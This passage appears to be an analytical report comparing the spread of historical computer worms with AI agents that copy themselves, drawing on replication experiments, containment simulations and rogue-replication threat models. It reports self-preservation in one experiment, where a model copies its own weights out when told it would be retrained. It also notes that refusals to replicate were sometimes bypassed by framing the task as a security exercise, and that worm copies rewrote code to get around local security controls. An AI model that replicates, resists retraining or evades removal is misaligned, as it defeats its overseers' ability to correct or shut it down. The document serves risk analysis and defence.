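量子位 reports that when each generation passed its notes on solving installation problems to the next, the success rate for installing the model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Older worms such as Code Red did not get better at infecting machines as they spread. An AI-driven worm that passes on such notes could become more efficient as it spreads, so its compromise rate might rise during an outbreak.

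The study's growth rate is an estimate. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the time for each copy at a day or more. The speed of the television boxes makes this plausible. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If a target took 300 requests and the model wrote 500 tokens for each, 15 boxes with a combined speed of 0.39 tokens a second would need about four and a half days per target.

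Even a large population of such devices would have little computing power. Kimwolf, a real botnet that did not depend on a language model, infected more than two million devices, mostly television boxes of this kind. Anthropic's researchers calculate that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 high-end GPUs. In groups of 15, two million devices could run 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but every copy would be extremely slow. Stanciuc adds that internet providers could notice large files passing between devices that normally have no reason to communicate, and could quarantine the affected customers.

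### Laboratory tests and actual use

Anthropic's researchers did not observe a self-spreading AI outside their test network, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Toronto worm also stayed inside its closed network. The Palisade chain crossed the public internet but attacked only machines that the researchers had rented and deliberately made vulnerable.

Guan and colleagues cite an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80% to 90% of an attack on real organisations. People made decisions at four to six points in each campaign, so the operation was not a worm.

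The other report, SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents turned to a worm on their own. The researchers gave three copies of a Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, conflicting goals for rewriting a shared piece of software, and the agents used self-replicating programs against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour seen in real deployments, but SecurityWeek reports the self-replicating programs only from the test. An agent can also write and release a conventional worm, which needs no model once it is running and can spread as fast as any other program of its size.

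## What set the speed, the ceiling and the decline in each case

The table compares the outbreaks and laboratory tests described so far and adds WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files on Windows computers in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. Each doubling time is ln 2 / K, with K taken from a fitted curve or from two counts during growth. A cell is empty where nobody measured the quantity.

| Case | Largest size | Doubling time | What limited speed | What ended growth | Decline |
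|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 359,000 addresses | 26 minutes | Waiting for replies from unused addresses | A timer, after the worm had infected much of the pool | Timer stopped the copies; owners patched about 1.5% of machines a day |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 275,000 addresses | 59 minutes | Same, with a smaller pool | Few uninfected hosts left | About 16 days for most owners to patch |
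| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000 to 100,000 hosts | 5.9 seconds | Bandwidth | Few uninfected hosts left | Traffic fell within hours; some copies lasted over eight years |
| Witty, 2004 | Up to 12,000 hosts | About 3 minutes | Bandwidth | Few uninfected hosts left | Half inactive after 12 hours |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of hosts | | Firewalls; later also people carrying USB drives | Probably few uninfected hosts left | Half-life of 1.5 years in the median country |
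| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 devices | 7.8 hours, after an initial burst | Slow devices, failed logins or the loader | Reboots balanced new infections | Down to 100,000 in three months |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A few hundred thousand hosts before the stop | | | Registration of one domain name | Still attacking machines two years later |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | 195 packages | | Waiting for developers to install a package | GitHub removed packages and blocked uploads | |
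| Toronto test, 2026 | 20 of 33 machines | | Hundreds of model requests per target | Slowing when the seven-day test ended | |
| Palisade chain, 2026 | 3 copies | | Breaking in and setting up a model | Researchers stopped it | |

### Finding the next host

Early in the July outbreak, a Code Red copy took about 37 minutes to infect its next host, although a dial-up modem could send the 4-kilobyte worm in under a second. A Slammer copy took about nine seconds, although the infecting packet took only a fraction of a millisecond to send. Both worms spent nearly all the remaining time trying addresses with nothing to infect.

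The Nimda worm of September 2001 spread quickly even though it was about 60 kilobytes, fifteen times the size of Code Red. Staniford and colleagues show that its probes of one laboratory rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. Nimda had at least five ways to spread, including e-mailing itself to addresses it found on its hosts and entering through back doors that Code Red II had left open. These routes led it to targets much faster than random scanning would have.

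A worm's size affects how fast it spreads if every probe carries a complete copy. If Slammer's packet had been ten times as large, the same connections would have sent about a tenth as many packets, and K would have fallen in proportion.

The newer cases fit less well. Shai-Hulud did not have to search, but it could spread only as people installed infected packages. The Palisade agents did not have to search either, so copying was the slow step.

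### The pool and other ceilings

Slammer, Witty and the August outbreak of Code Red nearly ran out of vulnerable hosts. Limited bandwidth capped Slammer's total scan rate, which delayed the last infections but did not prevent them. Mirai levelled off with some vulnerable devices uninfected, because reboots kept clearing the infection and leaving devices vulnerable again. Code Red's July outbreak and WannaCry stopped because of conditions written into their code.

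Slammer, the fastest worm, was also one of the smallest, infecting about a fifth as many hosts as Code Red and about an eighth as many as Mirai. It spread faster despite its smaller pool of vulnerable hosts because its scan rate was so much higher. Slower worms also had time to acquire new hosts. Conficker's author added USB drives and weak passwords as routes, and Mirai's operators lengthened its password list. With so few cases, the link between high speed and small size could be a coincidence, and the model allows a fast worm to have a huge pool.

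### Growth and removal

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues point out that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than viruses, while people clean and patch machines about as slowly as before. To stop Code Red's August outbreak by patching alone, owners would have had to patch about 1,100 times as fast as they did in late July.

Conficker's growth was an exception, since it continued for two years. Several removals were also quick, and none of them depended on thousands of owners each noticing the problem and acting. Witty destroyed its own hosts, Deutsche Telekom's automatic update helped clear Mirai from many infected routers within about two weeks, and npm deleted the infected Tensorlake release in about a day.

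### WannaCry and the registered domain

WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. On each new machine, the worm first tried to connect to one long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. It quit if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the machine's files and looked for more machines to infect.

In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Marcus Hutchins, who tracked botnets for the security company Kryptos Logic, describes how he triggered this check. Lookups of the domain began at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May. Hutchins got home at about 14:30 British time, obtained a copy of the worm, saw that the domain was unregistered and registered it. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to monitor botnets, and did not yet know that this one would stop the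 worm. Later he ran the worm with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the connection, the worm encrypted his test machine.

Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, estimates that the worm had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines before the kill-switch domain was registered. Hutchins's account places the registration between five and a half and nine and a half hours after the first lookups of the domain. If the worm started from one machine, it doubled every 18 to 32 minutes on average. The same rough calculation gives 45 minutes for Code Red and 56 for Conficker's first day.

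Hutchins believes the check was a badly designed way to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every lookup as if the domain existed. A worm can therefore be programmed to quit if it gets an answer from an unregistered domain. WannaCry always used the same domain, so registering it made copies everywhere quit as if they were in a sandbox. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) also mentions the theory that WannaCry's creators wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of control. The article argues that somebody was bound to register the domain, because researchers routinely register such domains.

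The domain stopped only the copies that could reach it, and Kryptos Logic reports that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked it by mistake. The company also had to keep its server online while a Mirai botnet, among others, flooded it with traffic. Its second report, also titled *WannaCry* (December 2017), counts about 900 million contacts with the domain, with the monthly number still rising. Each contact records a successful attack or a restart of an infected machine, so the total is a poor measure of how many machines were infected, but it does show that many were still unpatched.

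People also edited WannaCry to bypass its kill switch. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* analysed 5.1 million attacks on customers of the security company Sophos in the last three months of 2018. The attacks involved 12,481 different files, and the original worm appeared only 40 times. All 2,725 files that Sophos could obtain bypassed the kill switch. They also contained a damaged archive, so they spread without encrypting anything. The most common one dated from two days after the outbreak. These versions probably lasted because a worm that does no visible damage gives owners little reason to clean their machines.

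No defender could have stopped the other worms this way. Code Red, Slammer and Witty did not check with a server before continuing to spread, and Conficker kept spreading without instructions. Shutting down the loading servers would have stopped most Mirai variants, but dozens of operators ran their own. Shai-Hulud comes closest to an exception, because npm can delete infected packages for everyone.

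### How quickly containment has to act

Blocking a worm's traffic can slow its spread without waiting for owners to patch their machines. Moore and colleagues simulated two methods in a pool of 360,000 vulnerable hosts. Blocking by address discards everything from a list of infected machines, and somebody has to add each newly infected machine to the list. Blocking by content discards any message that matches the worm's code, so identifying one copy is enough to block all of them.

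In the first simulations, every network took part. The reaction time is the time between an infection and the block becoming active everywhere. The table gives the longest reaction time that kept infections below the stated share after 24 hours in 95% of runs.

| Scan rate of the worm | Share of pool infected | Blocking by address | Blocking by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a second (like Code Red) | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
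| 100 a second | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 a second | 10% | | 2 minutes |

The 20-minute limit follows from the formula for K. At 10 scans a second, K is 10 × 360,000 / 2^32 per second, or 3.0 per hour, so each infected host infects another about every 20 minutes. If its address is blocked within that time, it infects fewer than one other host on average, and the outbreak dies out. Blocking by content allows more time because the worm can spread freely at first, as long as the block arrives before it has infected many hosts.

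The real Code Red grew at about half the simulated rate, so defenders would have had roughly twice as long. Slammer's growth rate, K, was 7 per minute, compared with 5 for the simulated worm that made 1,000 scans a second. Scaling that worm's two-minute limit in proportion would have left defenders less than a minute and a half.

Blocking also has to cover almost the whole internet. For a worm like Code Red, with blocking by content after two hours, the researchers tested different groups of participants:

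- If 75% of customer networks filtered their own traffic, the worm still infected over a quarter of the pool within a day.
- If the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected less than 5%.
- Against a worm making 100 scans a second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted.

Large providers are more effective because they carry traffic between other networks. The top ten could intercept almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable hosts, but a fast worm can still spread widely through the few remaining paths.

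Moore and colleagues also discuss a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact new addresses. If every computer had such a limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, though its growth would still be exponential. In their simulations, they leave out the problem of recognising a new worm automatically and assume that all its copies have the same code. If every copy had different code, blocking by content would work no better than blocking by address.

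Few actual responses were fast enough. During Code Red, some networks filtered the worm by its content, but this protected only those networks. Many sites set up filters against Slammer within an hour, which was too late, though it would have been soon enough for Code Red.

Registering WannaCry's domain took several hours, but it then affected almost every copy that could reach the internet. Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the domain, guesses that the worm could have reached tens of millions of machines, though nobody measured this. If that is right, the few hundred thousand it did reach were around 1% of its potential pool, close to the strictest target in the simulations. Shai-Hulud's second wave lasted about four days despite npm's central control.

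### What the record leaves out

A worm that infects a few machines and dies out leaves almost no data, so the table is little help in estimating how often worms succeed. It overrepresents worms whose K was well above their removal rate and, among those, the ones that caused enough trouble that researchers studied them.

Scanning worms are also the easiest to detect because they send traffic to telescopes and honeypots. Rapid7 (2017) confirmed that most of the traffic its honeypots received on the file-sharing port between 12 and 14 May 2017 consisted of attempts to exploit the flaw WannaCry used. Even so, good early records are rare. CAIDA believes its Conficker data is among the few sets covering the first hours, and it had begun recording the file-sharing port only on the day Microsoft released the patch.

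Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 about worms that spread slowly, hidden in normal traffic, and argued that one could take over ten million hosts. A network telescope would miss such a worm. They were describing a possibility, and the lack of observed cases could mean either that nobody built one or that nobody noticed it.

Large infected populations can attract little attention, so news coverage is a poor guide to their size. In the first two days after its kill-switch domain was registered, WannaCry produced about 2% of the malicious traffic at Kryptos Logic's sinkholes and about 5% of the unique addresses. The rest came from other botnets, the largest of which reached 1.5 to 3 million addresses over weeks or months. Many botnets grow through spam or infected websites, so these figures are not evidence of undiscovered worms.

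Old infections can stay hidden too. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post about Carhart and Hoff's paper, reports that companies installing monitoring in industrial networks often find 10 to 70 different worms. Worms may therefore decline more slowly than estimated, because sinkholes cannot count machines on isolated networks.

### Whether large outbreaks became rarer

Code Red, Code Red II, Nimda, Slammer and Blaster all appeared between July 2001 and August 2003. Antonakakis and colleagues cite a doubling time of nine minutes for Blaster. The best-known outbreaks of the following fourteen years were more spread out: Witty in 2004, Conficker in 2008, Mirai in 2016, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Worms that spread worldwide within a day therefore seem to have become rarer, but this is a list of famous cases, not a systematic count. Conficker and Mirai still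 infected more machines than Code Red did.

A firewall that blocks incoming connections by default protects a computer from worms that find victims by scanning the internet. Conficker's first wave levelled off early, as one would expect if firewalls protected most machines. In July 2017, Kryptos Logic recorded six million contacts with WannaCry's domain in two days from one American cloud provider, and it attributes such spikes to changes in firewalls or other infrastructure. Both observations suggest that firewalls matter, but neither compares outbreaks before and after firewalls became standard.

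Automatic updates probably made outbreaks smaller and slower, but they have not prevented large ones. About two-thirds of Windows computers had the patch for Conficker's flaw within three months. If the unpatched machines were otherwise typical, this cut the carrying capacity, K, to about a third of what it would have been, but millions of machines remained vulnerable. WannaCry broke out after its patch had been available for two months. Mackenzie reports that more than 97% of detections at the time came from Windows 7, not the older Windows XP that many people blamed. Some companies also set up new machines from old copies of Windows, and WannaCry could infect these machines before they had downloaded their first update.

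Criminals can earn more from a machine whose owner does not notice the infection. NCSC Ireland, the country's cyber security centre, describes BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of devices whose operators sell access to home networks. Some devices were infected before they were sold, so the operators did not need a worm to reach them. BADBOX 2.0 shows that quiet botnets can be profitable, but it does not show that criminals gave up fast worms for that reason. Money also motivated noisier attacks. Asghari and colleagues report that almost a million people bought the fake anti-virus program that Conficker installed, for $50 to $100 each, and WannaCry's ransom demand alerted owners to the infection. Later versions of WannaCry spread quietly for years but could not earn a ransom because their encryption did not work.

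## Where the comparison with capable AI agents holds and where it fails

The speed of worms suggests an argument about AI agents that escape human control:

- Digital copies cost almost nothing to make.
- Worms are digital, and some worm populations have doubled in seconds or minutes.
- AI agents are digital.
- A population of escaped agents could therefore grow as fast.

Slammer's infections doubled in about six seconds because a single 404-byte packet both tested a machine and infected it, and because tens of thousands of reachable machines had the same flaw. Conficker was just as digital, but it spread partly on USB drives and took two years to peak. Being digital therefore does not explain why some worms were fast, so we can infer fast growth in AI agents from fast worms only if the agents have similar advantages.

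The first premise is true of files, but a working agent also needs a suitable processor for as long as it runs. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero because their worm runs on hijacked machines. That is right about money, but each copy still takes time to make and occupies a machine that an earlier copy had to find and take over.

The second premise holds for a small group of worms. Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the hardest part of building a highly damaging worm is getting an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the user. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that leaked in April 2017, and both struck within two months of the leak. Individual hackers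 regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, but better security has since made this much harder. Mirai, which guessed passwords, took hours to double after its initial burst.

The growth equation also applies to AI agents. Any population of copies grows while each copy makes more than one other before somebody removes it. An agent population's growth rate would depend on how long it takes to make a working copy, how quickly copies find new machines, how many machines can run the model, and how soon owners remove the copies.

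### Making a working copy

If every copy kept making new ones at the pace of Palisade's chain, one every 54 minutes, the population would double in 37 to 54 minutes, depending on how evenly the attempts were spaced. That range falls between the doubling times of Code Red's two outbreaks.

Matching Slammer's speed would require each machine to produce a new copy every 8.6 seconds. Sending the chain's model, which is at least 27 gigabytes, in that time would need a connection of 25 gigabits per second and would leave no time to break in or start the model.

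An agent that copies only its harness avoids the large transfer, but it still has to wait for a model to work out each attack, as the Toronto worm did.

Better software around the same models could shorten these times by fixing two common causes of failure. Air and colleagues report that when an agent broke in but failed to finish the copy, the usual causes were a transfer that timed out or a task that involved more text than the model can handle at once.

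Unlike worms, agents can also refuse to copy themselves. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests refused in 62% of first-generation runs, none of the second-generation runs and 78% of third-generation runs. Counting refusals as failures, only 6 of 421 third-generation runs produced a working copy. Refusals would be a weak defence against a deliberate release, because anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing, and Air's group found that describing the task as a security exercise sometimes prevented refusals.

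### Finding machines

An agent can search for new hosts with an ordinary scanning program instead of its language model, so in principle it can search as fast as a worm. But few machines are suitable. If 10,000 machines on the internet were reachable, vulnerable and able to run the model, a host making 10 random scans a second would find one about every 12 hours. At Slammer's early rate of 4,000 scans a second, it would find one about every two minutes.

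A real incident gives a rough idea of how many machines an agent may have to check. Evoke Security's *Rogue Agents* describes security tests in which a configuration mistake gave Anthropic's models access to the internet. One model scanned roughly 9,000 systems before compromising a web application with basic techniques. At 54 minutes each, 9,000 full attempts would take almost a year, so the model must have dismissed nearly all of these systems quickly. This is a single case, and the model was looking for a way in rather than a machine that could run a copy of it.

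Inside a company network, targets are much closer together, as Conficker's local scanning showed. An agent that got past a firewall could reach many machines quickly, but perhaps few of them would have a suitable processor.

### The pool of machines that can run the model

The need for a suitable processor rules out most machines that an ordinary worm could use. In the Toronto network, 28 of the 33 machines were set up without a GPU, so they could run only the harness.

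Guan and colleagues note that the two classes of GPU they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years. That figure overstates the number of potential hosts, because many of these GPUs are in machines that an outsider cannot reach. Air and colleagues judge that only a small fraction of servers exposed to the internet have a suitable GPU today, though they expect the number to grow as models shrink and more companies install GPUs. Their two smaller successful models could also run on a high-end home graphics card. Home computers are therefore potential hosts in principle, but most are behind routers that block incoming connections.

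The number of machines available to an escaped agent also depends on which model it runs on. The most capable models may need specialised equipment, and their developers keep the weights private, so an agent running on one would first have to steal its own weights. Air's group suggests that it could instead train a smaller model to imitate itself, or use a different model. Many more machines could then run its copies, but the copies would be less capable than the original.

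### Removal

How long copies survive depends on where they run. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. Owners of neglected devices take far longer. Conficker's variant C could not infect new machines, but its population took five to six months to halve.

A population of copies grows only if, without removals, it would double in less time than owners take to remove half of the infected machines. Anthropic's researchers expect a worm on cheap devices to double in days. Owners of television boxes would barely hinder it if they removed infections as slowly as Conficker's victims did. On company servers, removing half of the infections every ten days might be enough to stop the slower versions.

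The machines best able to run a model are probably also the ones their owners watch most closely. GPUs are expensive, and someone usually notices when one is running unauthorized work. The largest group of poorly watched machines is made up of devices that can hardly run a model.

Zhou and Freeman warn that a worm of this kind would have no central point to switch off. Code Red and Slammer had none either, and Slammer survived for more than eight years. A lack of central control makes the last copies hard to remove, but it does not make the population grow. Defenders can also shrink a population without finding every copy.

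### Illustration – how fast an agent population might double

This example combines measured success rates with invented conditions. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Each copy starts a new attempt every 54 minutes. With one attempt in three succeeding, as for Qwen3.6-27B, the compromise rate K is 60/54 × 1/3, or 0.37 per hour, and the doubling time is ln 2 / K, or 1.9 hours. (The 2.2 hours given earlier for the same case assumes that all copies finish their attempts at the same moment.)

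The table also uses success rates of 6% for the larger Qwen model's third generation and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 could copy only a weaker model, so the last column describes a future open model with Opus 4.6's skill.

| Share of attempts that meet a suitable machine | 6% success | 33% success | 81% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 hours | 1.9 hours | 46 minutes |
| 10% | 4.3 days | 19 hours | 7.7 hours |
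| 1% | 43 days | 7.8 days | 3.2 days |
| Smallest share that allows growth if owners remove half of the copies in 10 days | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The first three rows leave out removal. With removal, the population in the middle column at a 1% share would double in 35 days instead of 7.8, because new copies would only slightly outnumber removed ones.

The calculation assumes that:

- each copy makes one attempt at a time and never stops
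- an attempt on an unsuitable machine takes as long as any other
- later generations succeed as often as the first
- the pool is so large that copies do not run short of targets
- owners remove copies at a constant rate, as soon as they detect them, and fix the weakness.

The second assumption matters most at low shares. If the agent could reject an unsuitable machine in one minute, the 7.8 days would fall to about 5 hours. Better search tools could therefore speed up growth far more than better hacking skills.

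The example also assumes that each copy makes one attempt at a time, which underestimates the speed possible on some hardware. The newer GPUs in the Toronto experiment could each handle about six requests at once. If a copy could make six attempts in parallel without slowing down, and every target was suitable, the 1.9 hours would fall to 19 minutes, slightly faster than Code Red in July 2001.

Other assumptions make the example too fast. In the Palisade tests, success fell from one generation to the next, even though the targets had no normal defences. The ten-day median detection time could be wrong in either direction. It comes mainly from attackers who try to hide, and a machine that receives a huge file and starts running a model may stand out sooner. The minimum suitable share is inversely proportional to the detection time, so for the middle column it would be 1.6% with a five-day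 median and 0.4% with a twenty-day median.

Under different reasonable assumptions, the doubling time therefore ranges from minutes to weeks, or the population doesn't grow at all. No combination of these assumptions produces growth nearly as fast as Slammer's.

### Abilities that worms lack

#### Changing the method of attack

When owners patch the flaw that an agent has been using, the agent can look for another. Suppose there are 50 flaws, each present independently on 1% of machines. A worm that uses one flaw can infect 1% of machines, and patching that flaw everywhere ends the outbreak. An agent that can use all 50 can infect 39.5% of machines, and patching one flaw everywhere lowers this only to 38.9%.

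Real flaws tend to cluster on neglected machines, so they are not independent. Agents are also better at some attacks than others. The Toronto worm had a wide pool of targets, but parts of it were hard to capture. The worm succeeded in 72% of attempts to raise its access on a Linux machine it could already use, but in only 34% to 49% of attacks on web applications, Windows access controls and passwords.

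An agent could also write and release a conventional worm. With an exceptionally good exploit, the worm might spread in minutes, but its copies would not contain the agent. The number of captured machines could then grow at a worm's speed, while the number of running models would still depend on suitable hardware and large data transfers.

#### Renting or buying computers

An agent with money, or with a human accomplice, can rent machines without breaking into them, so patching does not reduce the number of machines it can rent. Air and colleagues put the price at $1 to $2 an hour for the single GPU their smaller models need, and $5 to $8 an hour for the pair their largest model needs. Running a thousand copies of a smaller model would therefore cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day.

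Growth would then depend on income. A copy that earns twice its rent can pay for one more copy, while a copy that earns less than its rent needs money from other copies to keep running. The Toronto and Palisade experiments did not test whether agents could earn money.

A company that rents out machines can close an account and remove every copy of an AI agent running under it at once, much as npm can delete an infected package. But the company must first identify the account, which may be difficult because ordinary customers rent the same machines to run the same models.

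#### Responding to defenders

Earlier worms adapted to defenders only through their human operators. Conficker's author released new versions over several months, and Mirai's operators added passwords and fixed mistakes. An agent could make such changes itself on each machine where it met an obstacle, and some copies of the Toronto worm rewrote their own code to get around local security controls. Guan and colleagues also designed their worm so that surviving copies could reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned.

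The experiments do not show how well the worm would work against people trying to stop it. The Toronto network had no active defenders, and the researchers deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide.

### Defenders can use AI too

Guan and colleagues propose adapting their prototype into a tool that finds and fixes weaknesses in an organisation's own network. Fixing them before an outbreak starts would shrink the pool of vulnerable machines and lower K in the growth model. They also recommend dividing networks so that one captured machine cannot reach all the others.

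Finding flaws sooner would help only if owners also installed the fixes faster than they did before Code Red, Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry. AI could speed up testing and installation in some organisations, but a factory that can stop its machines only twice a year would still have to wait to install them.

AI could make a bigger difference to detection. In the illustration, where 10% of attempts reach a suitable machine and a third of those succeed, the population doubles in 19 hours. Detection that takes ten days hardly slows this growth, but automated monitoring that found and disconnected half of the infected machines within 19 hours would stop it.

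Defenders may struggle to recognise the copies, because the Palisade agents used at least four methods to transfer the weights and set up each new machine differently. Without a single pattern to block, defenders would have to block infected machines one by one. With Slammer, they would have had under nine seconds to block each machine. Against an agent with a K of 0.37 per hour, they would have 2.7 hours, which is enough for an automatic system and sometimes for a person.

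It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and experienced forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. They asked how giving trusted defenders a capable model four months before its open release would affect the risk from worms. The median respondent thought it would reduce the risk, but answers varied widely on how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough, which fits the slow patching after earlier outbreaks.

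### Copies, work and power

The number of copies is a poor measure of what a population of agents can do. One copy running at the speed of Anthropic's linked television boxes would take 30 days to write a million tokens, and adding thousands more copies would not make it faster.

The combined computing power of many slow copies is useful only for work that divides into many small, separate parts, such as trying passwords on many devices. Finding a flaw in a complicated program may take a long series of steps that depend on one another, and adding copies does not shorten it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so if one copy fails at a task, a thousand may fail too.

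Adding copies can even leave the total work unchanged, as happened when several Slammer hosts shared one full connection.

Power depends on other things, such as money, access to important systems, and the ability to coordinate. Conficker infected millions of machines, but its author lost control of most of them and never used them for a large attack. Mirai's 600,000 weak devices could knock websites offline because that kind of attack needs little more than bandwidth. A few copies of a capable agent inside an important company might do more harm than a million on household devices, so slow growth doesn't guarantee safety.

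### Rogue replication and its sceptics

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out its rogue replication threat model in 2024. As Air and colleagues summarise it, the model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. This class is broader than worms, because such agents can also obtain computers without breaking into them. Slow growth also matters less if they can avoid removal for long enough.

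Later discussion of METR's work puts more weight on general ability. The 2026 forum post *algorithmic perfection* attributes to METR the view that rogue replication requires a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours, meaning that the agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a full working week. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, they would grow from ten hours to 40 in eight months. METR also examined agents working inside four leading AI companies in early 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises METR's finding that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments.

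Air's group distinguishes a worm that someone releases deliberately from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. They consider the first feasible, since every model that copied itself in their tests is publicly available. The evidence for the second comes from artificial situations. In one experiment they cite, Claude 3 Opus copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, it did so in 0.5%. In another, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of computers and pressured to keep a service running. These results show that some models will try to copy themselves under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in ordinary use.

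Guan and colleagues think self-sustaining AI worms are already possible. Some security researchers outside the project agree that openly available models are good enough. Daniel dos Santos of the security company Forescout told CSO that many of these models can find and exploit flaws with the right harness, and that the Toronto work extends this to worms that adapt as they spread. He did not say how large or fast such an outbreak would be.

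Anthropic's study of cheap devices has drawn the sharpest criticism. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the experiments and thought the setup was engineered to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

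Kurtzer's first two objections are fair for the test on emulated devices, where a larger model on a separate server directed the copying and the devices required no login. Both objections are weaker against the Palisade tests, where Qwen models broke into web applications and copied their own weights. The complaint about agency applies to all these experiments, because researchers told the agents what to do. It matters less for a worm released by a criminal, who would give the instructions.

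Anthropic's predicted timing is also uncertain. Zhou and Freeman expect that by the end of 2026 small models will match the model that directed their test, but only if small models keep improving at their past rate. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) notes that the researchers called their estimate rough because it is based on one type of device and one earlier botnet.

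*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems. That is right in three respects, since older worms also grew exponentially, infected neglected devices and were slow to be cleaned up. However, AI agents' ability to work out a new attack for each machine is new, and it weakens the defence that worked best against older worms, which was to close the one opening they used.

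Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model much better at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. If that many hackers could develop such exploits, the conditions for fast conventional worms would return, even if no AI agent ever copied itself.

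### Replication in the laboratories' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one calls for. Replication has lost its place in two of them, as Air and colleagues describe:

| Framework | Earlier role of replication | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Triggered the safeguards of ASL-3, a stricter security level | A "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 (version 2.0, 2024); no longer among the ASL-3 thresholds (version 3.0, 2026) |
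| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A tracked ability that could hold up a release | A research category that does not hold up releases (version 2, 2025) |

During the same period, models became much better at copying themselves in tests. The two developments are compatible if replication is a poor measure of danger. Many steps in replication, such as renting a server and installing software, require only ordinary technical skill, while the most serious harms may require expert ability. If so, a company can reasonably tie its safeguards directly to those harms.

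Replication is useful as a threshold because it comes early. A model that cannot keep itself running outside its developer's control is unlikely to pose most of the dangers of an independent agent, so a company that shows its model cannot replicate also has evidence against those dangers. This argument offers less reassurance once models pass replication tests.

Another reason to keep testing for self-replication is that a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot recall copies on other people's machines. The UK AI Security Institute still tests for self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control, and Anthropic published its study of cheap devices after dropping replication from its ASL-3 thresholds.
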